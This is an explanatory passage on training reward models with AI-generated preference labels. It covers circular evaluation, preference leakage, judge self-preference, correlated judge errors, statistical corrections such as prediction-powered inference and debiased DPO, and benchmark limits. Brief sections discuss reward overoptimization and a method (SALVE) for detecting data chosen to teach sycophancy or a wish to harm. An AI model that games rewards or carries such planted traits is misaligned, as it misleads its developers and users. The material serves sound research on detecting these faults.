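| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, but the profile made the judges rate texts as more offensive, as a stereotype would suggest. For Black annotators, the profile exaggerated a real difference. In both cases, adding the profile made the judges match the group less well, lowering their similarity score by 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.035 for women. Combining the two profiles lowered it by 0.087. Profiles improved the match for every group in models without instruction tuning, but those models matched people less well to begin with.

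Profiles had limited effects in Lee, Sharma and colleagues' study too. Five of the six models still rated the Chinese images more like the Chinese annotators did, even when told to answer as an American. But results vary by model. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), people found headlines that leaned towards their own political side more credible. When simulating participants, GPT 5.2 reproduced 86% of that difference, while a Llama model reproduced none. Even a model that reproduces the average difference between two groups can miss the variation within each.

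Information about individual people works better than a demographic label in at least one case. Epstein and colleagues asked each participant 25 calibration questions and used the answers to adjust the tuned model's predictions for that person. The adjustment raised the correlation between the predictions and individuals' ratings from 0.29 to 0.33. A developer could generate many labels from such a model, but would first need real answers from every person the labels are meant to represent.

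### Letting the public write the principles

Developers can also let the public choose the labeller's principles, as in Collective Constitutional AI. In our example, the secular reply would win if the two groups voted on which reply was better, but if they wrote a principle instead, they might agree that the chatbot should follow the user's lead on religion. Generated labels suit this approach because the labelling model only has to apply the public's principles to new cases.

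The process still has to be representative. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one attempt to make a constitution more participatory, and it included only people from the United States. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) instead makes the human feedback used as labels demographically representative, and tests whether this moves the trained model closer to criteria chosen by a representative panel.

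Someone also has to condense many opinions into a short text, and models are not yet reliable judges of whether that text represents those opinions fairly. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models and people rated how well summaries represented a person's opinion, and the correlation between their ratings never exceeded 0.4. Even a fair summary leaves the labeller room to interpret. Nearly everyone could vote for a principle such as "be truthful", but the labeller would still have to choose between expert consensus and a balance of views, a choice on which PRISM's participants disagreed.

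## How can circular evidence be recognised?

A reward model that has learned its labeller's preferences will do well on any test that rewards those preferences. Such a test is circular because the training labels and the standard used to check the reward model share an ancestor, meaning a model, model family or dataset that shaped both. A high score may still be deserved, but the reward model would also score highly if the labeller were consistently wrong, so we can't tell from the score which is the case.

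### Drawing the ancestry of a result

A developer can look for a shared ancestor by recording where each part of a result came from. Suppose a company trains a reward model with help from a fictional model family called Juniper.

| Part of the result | Source |
|---|---|
| Training answers | Several unrelated models |
| Training labels | Juniper Large |
| Starting model | An unrelated open model |
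| Test answers | Several unrelated models |
| Test labels | Juniper Small |

Juniper supplied both sets of labels, so the test is circular. If a gold reward model had scored the test, the chart would also have to include the gold model's starting model, training answers and training labels. In LENS's evaluation, for example, the gold model had learned mostly from other models' labels and may have had the same starting model as LENS.

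The company's reward model agrees with Juniper Small on 90% of 1,000 test pairs. The company has several people judge the same pairs, and the reward model agrees with their majority on only 68%. Suppose Juniper Small and the majority chose the same winner on 700 pairs. The reward model must then have matched both on 640 of those pairs. On the other 300, where they disagreed, it matched Juniper Small 260 times and the majority 40 times.

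In general, if the reward model agrees with the judge at rate A_J and with people at rate A_H, and the judge agrees with people at rate q, the reward model sides with the judge on this share of the disputed pairs:

1/2 + (A_J − A_H) / (2(1 − q)).

Here that is 1/2 + 0.22/0.6, or 87%. If the reward model had split the disputed pairs evenly, it would have scored 79% on both tests. The 87% suggests that the model learned something specific to Juniper, but doesn't prove it, because Juniper may have been right on some of the disputed pairs.

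### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a relationship between the model that generates training data and the model that judges the outcome can inflate a result. They call this effect preference leakage and distinguish three relationships: the two can be the same model, one can be a fine-tuned version of the other or trained on its outputs, or they can belong to the same family.

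In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, the students, on each set of answers. They chose students that had not been instruction-tuned, because that tuning might already have taught them another model's habits. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two benchmarks.

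The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers being compared, averaged over both teachers' students. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other teacher's student 40%, each student averages 50%, so the score is 20%.

For the two kinds of student, the scores were 23.6% and 27.9% when GPT-4o was paired with Gemini, 16.4% and 21.9% when Llama was paired with Gemini, and −0.1% and 1.7% when GPT-4o was paired with Llama. GPT-4o and Llama may have judged each other's students fairly, or they may have the same bias, which the score can't detect because it depends on a difference between judges.

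Li and colleagues then varied the relationship, using GPT-4o and Gemini with one kind of student:

| Relationship between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, similar version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

In the inheritance experiment, the original teacher model still favoured a new student model trained on an earlier student's answers. Tracing the training data only to its immediate source would have missed the new student's connection to the teacher.

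These scores come from students that imitated whole answers. In another experiment, closer to generated preferences, the large models only chose between pairs of answers, and the students learned from those choices through DPO. The score fell to 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 53% and 47%. Labels therefore seem to cause much less leakage than text does, although Li and colleagues didn't train a separate reward model.

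Leakage rose with the share of generated data in the training mix, with no clear safe threshold. It was also hard to detect by asking the judges, who identified their own students' answers only 30% to 53% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. But a small classifier trained on the answers could tell which of three students had written a given answer 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

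### Do current judges favour their relatives?

Counting how often a judge picks its own family's answers is a poor test of bias, because those answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four families of open models judged one another's answers, with no model judging its own. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi hardly biased at all. Most of that difference arose because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

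The researchers then kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers by 7.6 points more than the other judges did, and the Yi judge favoured Yi's answers by the same margin. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. It persisted after the researchers controlled for human verdicts on a sample of the answers, although the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of that sample. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to it, with each token given about twice the probability on average. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, so judges may partly be rewarding familiar text.

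In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to eight recent models. Each model answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other models ranked them about second on average, so its gap could hardly have exceeded one place.

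Hiding the writers' names does little to stop judges favouring their own answers. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the average gap shrank slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Removing the scoring guide also made little difference. Their physician review is unfinished, so we don't yet know whether doctors would agree with the judges that favoured their own answers or with the other judges.

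When a program can check the answer, we know which judgements are right. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to judge whether pieces of code would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mistakenly pass failing code that it had written as failing code from an unrelated model. These mistakes were rare, since GPT-5 was 97% accurate overall. They also may not reflect favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code may misunderstand it again when judging that code. Either way, the judge misses the kinds of mistakes it tends to make as a writer.

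Not every judge model favours itself or its relatives. On a set of checkable writing instructions, Pombal and colleagues found a statistically significant self-preference in only two of 12 judges. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern among its judges. A shared ancestor is a reason to check for inflated scores, but the amount of inflation has to be measured for the particular models involved.

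### Why can a gold reward model hide the same fault?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the gold reward model to study what happens when a policy is optimised too strongly. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against them, and scored the results with the gold model. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

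d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original, and α and β are fitted constants. The gold score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, even though the smaller model's score keeps rising.

This experiment is circular by design, because the gold model supplies both the training labels and the final scores. That is reasonable for measuring how far a policy can depart from the source of the labels, but it doesn't show how far the policy departs from what people want, which Gao and colleagues list as the main limitation. If the gold model and the smaller one both score long answers too highly, the gold score can keep rising while people like the answers less.

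Later researchers kept the method but chose a gold model much larger than the reward models being tested. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the difference in size simulates human preferences too complex for a reward model to capture fully. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites the size difference to justify using a gold model in place of human labellers. A larger gold model is harder to imitate, but it can still share its origins with the models it is used to test.

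In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much a shared pretraining run matters. They pretrained the same model five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version into five reward models per task. These were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them picked the best of several answers, reward models from the same pretraining run scored its pick higher than those from other runs did. Judging the picks with a gold model from the same run would therefore have hidden part of the error.

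Reward models from different pretraining runs still shared some errors. In one case, they all gave a favourable score to a long reply that failed to answer the question. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains formally why combining reward models can cancel their independent errors but not the ones they share. Eisenstein and colleagues' main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it could share these errors too. They therefore added a judge that was not trained on that data.

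### Tests that can expose a circular result

The easiest test is to replace the judge with one from an unrelated family and keep the answers fixed. If the Juniper-trained reward model's agreement with the judge fell from 90% to 72%, much of the original agreement was probably specific to Juniper, provided the new judge was about as competent. If it fell only to 88%, the reward model might be good, or the two families might share a bias.

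Comparing a policy's gains under a model judge with its gains under human judges can reveal a bias that model families share. Suppose a model judge prefers the new policy to the old one 70% of the time, while people prefer it 55% of the time. With 400 human comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 points, which is small enough to establish a 15-point gap but not a 3-point one. This test misses flaws that people also overlook, such as a false claim that nobody checks.

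The disputed-pairs calculation is more specific, but it needs a control. The company could have an unrelated model relabel the same training answers, then train a second reward model on those labels from the same starting model. If the original reward model agrees with Juniper on 87% of disputed pairs and the second on 55%, the change of labels must explain most of the difference. If both agree with Juniper on 87%, Juniper may be right, the labellers may share a preference, or the starting model may already have had that preference.

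A reward model trained on randomly shuffled labels can't learn the labeller's preferences, so any consistent leaning probably came from the starting model. Reversing the labels, as Magistrali and colleagues did, shows whether an effect comes from the labels or from the texts themselves. Neither control tests whether the labeller's preferences match people's.

A developer can also examine the training data for traits a model would learn from it. Hu and colleagues use a method called SALVE to search for a written instruction that would make a model behave as if it had trained on the data. They first freeze the model and put a block of numbers where the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, would normally go, then adjust the numbers until the model fits the data well. Next, they prompt the model to state its system prompt in words. They build the text one sentence at a time, scoring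 64 candidates per round against a sample of the data and keeping the best four.

SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number sequences written by models that had been told to love an animal, and 18 of them named the animal. None of the prompts from seven other search methods did. Hu and colleagues then applied SALVE to the comparisons they had selected to teach sycophancy or a wish to harm people. One language model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training would change behaviour, and another checked whether any guess matched the trait. For almost every model tested, at least one of three searches produced a prompt that usually led to a correct guess. Randomly selected preference data almost always produced generic prompts, with success rates near zero.

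SALVE doesn't need test labels, so a trait can't go undetected just because a biased judge rewards it. But the text it recovers can include made-up details. One prompt for sycophancy included "I will only compliment you" along with a warning about being judgmental about carbs. A single prompt is also likely to capture only the strongest effects. Even when SALVE finds a real trait, people still have to decide whether they want it.

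### How independent are unrelated models?

An unrelated judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Choosing one from a different company doesn't guarantee this, because model families often share pretraining text and training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some of this difference may arise because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. But more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company made each model.

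Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine judges from seven families decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. The correction for related observations, used earlier for copied labels, gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

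With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Question difficulty explains little of the correlation, which fell to an average of 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty.

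The strongest models may be even less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons from RewardBench. Each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges each err with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, then when one is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too is

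p + ρ(1 − p).

With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, a second judge would also be wrong on about 60% of the items the first gets wrong, so replacing one of these judges with another would expose only about 40% of its mistakes. Some of this correlation may come from faulty reference labels, since good judges will all be marked wrong together when the benchmark is wrong. This matters most for accurate judges, which have few real errors.

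Adding a judge with a different level of ability may help more than adding one from a different company. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's own models (0.40), but the correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. A weaker judge can therefore be a useful check on a strong one, although many of their disagreements will be the weaker judge's mistakes.

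Judges can also agree with each other as much as people do and still agree poorly with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from five companies with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the correlation was 0.36 between judges and 0.36 between people, but only 0.21 between judges and people. On whether an answer met checkable requirements, the correlation between judges and people was 0.42, close to the 0.47 between people. Averaging more judges brought the scores closer to what the judges had in common, not closer to the human ratings. A developer with only the judges' scores would have had no sign that people rated the language differently.

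## Can a small human sample correct a large generated one?

If people label a few hundred of the comparisons that a model has labelled, a developer can measure how far the model's verdicts differ from theirs and subtract the difference. The human labels here measure the model's remaining errors, whereas the SynPref-40M team gave human examples to its labelling models to improve their verdicts.

### Subtracting the judge's error

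Suppose a model judge compares a new system's answers with an old system's on 10,000 prompts, and the new system wins 62% of the time. On another 400 prompts, drawn at random from the same source, both the judge and people choose a winner. The new system wins 61% of these according to the judge and 54% according to people. The judge overstates the new system's win rate by 7 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the new system is 62 − 7 = 55%.

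Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) and proved that its confidence intervals are valid whatever model makes the predictions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds the condition that the human labels must not also have been used to train the predictor. If the developer had tuned the judge on those 400 pairs, the judge's errors on them would be unusually small and the interval would be too narrow.

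Let J be 1 when the judge picks the new system and 0 otherwise, and let H be the same for people. With N pairs that only the judge labelled and n that both labelled, the variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(J)/N + Var(J − H)/n.

More judge labels make the estimate of the judge's win rate more precise, but only more human labels reduce the uncertainty about the judge's error. The uncorrected 62% has a margin of error of about 1 point, but it measures the judge's preferences rather than people's. If the judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs, the corrected 55% has a margin of about 4.9 points. The 400 human labels alone would give the same margin, so the 10,000 judge labels don't make the estimate any more precise in this case.

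*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by averaging the corrected estimate with the human-only one, using a weight λ on the corrected estimate that makes the variance as small as possible. In the example λ is about 0.5, and the result is 54.5% with a margin of 4.3 points. The share of human labels saved is

ρ² / (1 + n/N),

where ρ is the correlation between J and H. When each side wins about half the time, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The table assumes that judge labels are practically unlimited.

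| Judge's agreement with people | Correlation | Change in human labels needed, simple correction | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 60% more | 4% fewer |
| 75% | 0.5 | none | 25% fewer |
| 85% | 0.7 | 40% fewer | 49% fewer |
| 95% | 0.9 | 80% fewer | 81% fewer |

Halving the human work therefore takes about 85% agreement, which is more than people reach with each other on many preference datasets.

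When labels are unbalanced, a judge that often agrees with people doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose 90% of a system's answers are safe, and a judge picks 90% of all the answers at random and calls them safe. It agrees with people 82% of the time and gets the overall share of safe answers right, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are unsafe.

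### When the saving can't exceed a factor of two

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better than the weighted version of prediction-powered inference when verdicts are binary and the method doesn't model individual prompts. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. In that case, even unlimited judge labels help no more than doubling the human sample would.

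Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge is right about 90 of the 100 answers. The judge's labels save the most human work when all 10 of its mistakes are rejections of good answers, so it catches all 10 real failures. In that case, half of its 20 rejections are false alarms, and its labels save 44% of the work.

The theorem applies to tests of reward models. The true score is how often the reward model picks people's choice, and the judge's version is how often the reward model picks the judge's choice. If the reward model predicts people's choices at least as well as the judge does, using the judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. At the accuracies given earlier for Arena votes (77.3% for Skywork-Reward-V2 and 67.7% for GPT-4o), using GPT-4o's verdicts could reduce the number of votes needed to test the reward model by at most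 about 24%.

Dorner and colleagues found that the limit also held in most cases the theorem doesn't cover. When GPT-4 judged six chatbots on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, the best possible saving was below a factor of two for all six. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, judges that gave one verdict per answer exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Today's judges are stronger, but so are the models they evaluate, and the limit depends on how the two compare. Larger savings are possible where judging is much easier than answering, or where developers have plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator.

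The correction also has to be measured separately for each system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge's errors may differ between the systems it compares, so subtracting the same 7 points from each may be wrong. By Dorner and colleagues' worst-case calculation, a judge with 85% agreement could overrate one system by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Its uncorrected scores are therefore guaranteed to rank two systems correctly only if they are more than 30 points apart.

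### Why mixing in human labels doesn't remove the bias

The obvious way to use a human sample in training is to add it to the generated labels. The labeller in the earlier example picks the concise answer 35% of the time, while people pick it 60% of the time. If the labeller judges 10,000 comparisons and people judge another 1,000, the concise answer wins 37% of the combined set. The best-fitting reward gap is −0.52, compared with −0.62 without the human labels, so the reward model still scores the longer answer higher.

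Human labels would have to make up 60% of the mixture just to produce a tie, and generating more labels makes this harder by reducing the human share. Human labels are mainly valuable for showing how the generated labels are wrong, but mixing the two sets only adds them to the count.

### Correcting the training loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the subtraction to DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons. People label a small set of pairs, and the model labels those pairs as well as the large set. The debiased loss is

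average of ℓ(model's label) over the large set − average of w × [ℓ(model's label) − ℓ(person's label)] over the human set,

where ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss and w is a weight, equal to 1 if the same writer produced the answers in both sets. In the example about length, the corrected loss is the one that human labels would have given on the large set, so the concise answer wins 60% of the time and the gap is 0.41.

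When the model and the person agree, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, let u be the policy's implicit reward for the model's choice minus its reward for the person's choice. The bracket then equals

−log sigmoid(u) + log sigmoid(−u) = −u.

Each disputed pair therefore adds a penalty of w × u, divided by the number of human pairs. This penalty never levels off, so a flexible policy could overfit by pushing u further and further below zero on a few disputed pairs to keep lowering the loss. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their guarantees by assuming bounded rewards. The same algebra works for the Bradley-Terry loss of a separate reward model, although they tested only policies.

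The weights matter when the human-labelled answers came from a different writer than those in the large set, as they do when a developer reuses a public dataset, because the labeller may make different mistakes on them. For each answer in a pair, Xia and colleagues divide the probability that the large set's writer would produce it by the probability that the human set's writer would, then multiply the two ratios. If both answers are twice as likely in the large set, the pair counts four times. These ratios can become extreme in long texts. If the large set's writer gives every token a 5% higher probability, it gives a 100-token answer about 130 times the probability, and a pair of such answers has a weight of more than 17,000. A few human labels could then determine the whole correction. In their experiments, Xia and colleagues estimated the weights with a classifier trained to tell the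 two sources apart.

### Correcting the win rate during training

Their other method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. At each step, the policy writes one answer to a prompt and the reference model, usually the policy's starting version, writes two. The judge estimates how likely the policy's answer is to beat each of the reference model's answers. The method averages these estimates, subtracts the judge's weighted error on the human set, and updates the policy to raise the result, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This applies prediction-powered inference to a win rate that changes as the policy is updated.

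The weights have to change with the policy. As the policy moves away from the answers people labelled, fewer of their labels remain relevant and the correction becomes less stable. To reduce this instability, the algorithm limits how large or small a weight can be, which reintroduces some bias. The theoretical results apply to weights without these limits.

### What the guarantees assume

For debiased DPO, Xia and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall in average reward, compared with the best policy under the same penalty, is at most of the order of

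(1/(βε)) × [(v/N)^(1/4) + (vν/n)^(1/4) + √ν × error in the weights].

Here β is the strength of the penalty, v measures the flexibility of the policy class, and ν is how often the labeller disagrees with people. A better labeller reduces the number of human labels needed. Because of the fourth root, halving the human part of the bound takes 16 times as many labels. Under stronger assumptions, the fourth root becomes a square root, and halving that part takes four times as many.

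The bound assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy class can represent their rewards, and that both sets have the same distribution of prompts. It also requires the reference model to give every possible answer a probability of at least ε, which is hard to satisfy for text with a useful value of ε. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability below 10⁻³⁰, so 1/ε exceeds 10³⁰. The theorem describes how the error shrinks as labels accumulate, but a developer can't use it to work out how many labels to buy.

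DIPO's strongest guarantee is about evaluating a fixed policy. One version of its win-rate estimate uses the judge's exact probabilities. If those probabilities converge on people's, this version is as precise in large samples as any regular estimator can be. If the weights are correct, a judge that stays biased makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### Results on sentiment, summaries and dialogue

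A February 2026 version of the paper reports the win rates below. The last column shows policies trained only on trusted labels. The other policies were trained on a mixture of trusted and untrusted labels, with or without the correction. IPO is DIPO without the correction.

| Test | Uncorrected mixture | Corrected | All labels trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
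| Dialogue, DPO | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue with a weak model's labels, DPO | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| Positive film reviews, IPO | 79.9% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| Summaries, IPO | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue, IPO | 57.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% |

Debiased DPO recovered about 90% of the lost performance in the first two rows, where the researchers made the untrusted labels by flipping good ones. It recovered 60% in the third row, which is the more realistic test because the errors came from an actual weak labeller that agreed with the trusted one on 62% of pairs.

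The evidence for DIPO is weaker. It recovered 29% to 46% of the lost performance. A simpler version of IPO that trains on a fixed set of pairs did about as well without any correction, scoring 86.8%, 73.1% and 60.1% on the same three tests. A variant called DIPO+ gives human labels more influence and scored higher on all three, but it also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the reference model, which could explain some of the improvement.

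None of these comparisons includes a policy trained only on the small trusted sample, so we can't tell how much the untrusted labels contributed once corrected. Models also judged the results, and in some tests the judge was the model that had supplied the trusted labels. The results show that the correction can recover a trusted labeller's preferences, but that labeller wasn't a person. The paper's December version uses more realistic biases towards the first answer, longer answers and the labeller's own likely wording, and 20% of the data has trusted labels. It reports that both methods improve on the uncorrected mixture and approach training on trusted labels alone, but Claude Haiku 5.5 stands in for people on summaries and dialogue.

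### Can a developer correct a bias without human labels?

A cheaper approach is to estimate how much a judge likes length from its own verdicts and subtract that. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this is impossible from ordinary comparisons. In their model, the judge's preference for answer A over answer B depends on

θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ,

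where θ is an answer's quality, x is its length, c is the judge's bias towards length, and κ is its bias towards the answer shown first. Adding any amount δ × x to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every prediction unchanged. The verdicts therefore can't show how much of a long answer's advantage is quality. The researchers varied c on 48 sets of real verdicts and found no change at all in how well the model fitted, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Position bias is different, because a developer can show the same pair in both orders.

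A statistical correction depends on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. The same adjustment can therefore remove a real preference from one dataset and a bias from another. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to score higher, and correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%. On a subset of LLMBar, a benchmark whose worse answers are superficially attractive, a correction fitted with the help of human labels raised agreement with people from 58% to 86%.

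A few trusted labels can show which case applies. Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if it doesn't reduce agreement with those labels. With 10 or more labels, this rule allowed no harmful corrections in 60 test sets, which puts the true rate of such errors below about 6%. But it allowed only 34% of the useful corrections with 10 labels and 59% with 40.

They also propose writing the same content at two lengths, so that quality cancels out and the judge's choice reveals c, its preference for length, without any human labels. This method doesn't show whether people share that preference, which Bharadwaj and colleagues tested by asking people about rewritten pairs.

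### When a less biased judge is less informative

Developers can also tell a judge to ignore a misleading feature. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), naming the bias in the prompt raised one Gemma model's accuracy from 51% to 75% on tests of undue deference to authority. Having a judge criticise its own first verdict often worked better and rarely reduced accuracy.

But tests of bias can miss harmful side effects of correcting it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied judges that favour answers with citations. Given two answers with the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with added citations 86% of the time. Strict instructions turned all of these choices into ties, which is the correct result. The researchers then used 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a step of the supporting evidence. Two annotators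 both preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. The table shows how often each judge preferred it.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore citation style | Told to put correctness first | Two-step judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91% | 71.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 97% | 43% | 96.5% |

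Nearly all the lost verdicts became ties, even though the correctness-first prompt explicitly allowed judges to use the completeness of the evidence as a tiebreaker. People judged only 12% of Claude's ties to be ties, so these weren't signs of reasonable doubt. An even stricter prompt reduced GPT-5.5 to 2%, but mostly because it told judges to declare a tie whenever the final answers matched.

In two-step judging, the model first rewrites each answer as a plain record of its claims, reasoning and missing support, then compares the two records. This restored most of the lost verdicts but cost more than five times as much. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the first step may involve some judging, because it notes what is missing.

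A developer with a human sample has less reason to accept such a loss. Prediction-powered inference already removes the judge's average bias, and it saves more human labeling when the judge's verdicts track people's more closely from pair to pair. If a judge with 75% agreement turned a third of its verdicts into ties at random, the saving would fall from 25% to about 17%, even if its average became no more biased. The best prompt for this purpose is the one that makes the judge's verdicts correlate most strongly with the human labels, which may not be the one that scores best on a test of bias.

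## Which tests against held-out human judgments are adequate?

A developer who has corrected generated labels with human ones still has to test whether the reward model agrees with people. Most developers start with public benchmarks. In many of these, the answer labeled better is the correct one, and few of the labels record what a person preferred.

### Where do the benchmarks' labels come from?

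RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers an alternative called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), with one part for human preference and one for correctness. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built mostly from unreleased questions by real users. In most of it, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Two other common benchmarks are RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects changes in content without being influenced by changes in style, and JudgeBench, which draws on difficult test sets such as the coding test LiveCodeBench.

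| Benchmark | Who wrote the answers | What set the labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly models, from earlier test sets | Earlier labels or known right answers, with checks by hand |
| RewardBench 2 | 20 models, plus some people | A different method for each of six domains |
| PPE Preference | 20 chatbots | Votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena |
| PPE Correctness | Four models | Answer keys and programs |
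| RM-Bench | Models | Which answer is correct |
| JudgeBench | Models | Which answer is correct |

Only PPE Preference consists entirely of elicited preferences. Its 16,038 votes are the ones on which Liu and colleagues compared Skywork-Reward-V2 with GPT-4o.

RewardBench 2 uses generated labels in two domains, which make up 52% of its questions and a third of the overall score. For the 475 factual questions, two language models judged each answer, and the researchers kept the label if both agreed. For the 495 questions about staying on topic, a model answered the real question once and slightly altered versions of it three times. The answer to the real question is always labelled the best, much as in RLCD. The researchers checked this method but not every item. People checked the answers more closely in the other domains, including every item on mathematics and safety. Malik and colleagues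 deliberately avoided preference votes because they wanted to test skills and consider preferences subjective. That aim is reasonable, but it means a high score mainly shows that a reward model recognises good work, which is only part of what people value.

Some newer benchmarks deal with differences between users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) collected human ratings for all 2,830 of its comparisons, and these agreed with its model judge 97.5% of the time. People rarely agree that closely with each other about preferences, so few of these comparisons can be close calls. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can adapt to different preferences, including when users phrase the same preference in different ways. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer only 49% of the time.

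### Does a gain on one benchmark carry over to others?

Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't consistently improve results elsewhere. Three models from their results show how much the ranking can change:

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 70.2 |
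| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 59.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 67.6 |

INF-ORM scores 8 points higher than GPT-4o on RewardBench but 3.5 points lower at predicting users' votes. The smallest Skywork model predicts those votes slightly better than INF-ORM does, with less than a hundredth of the parameters.

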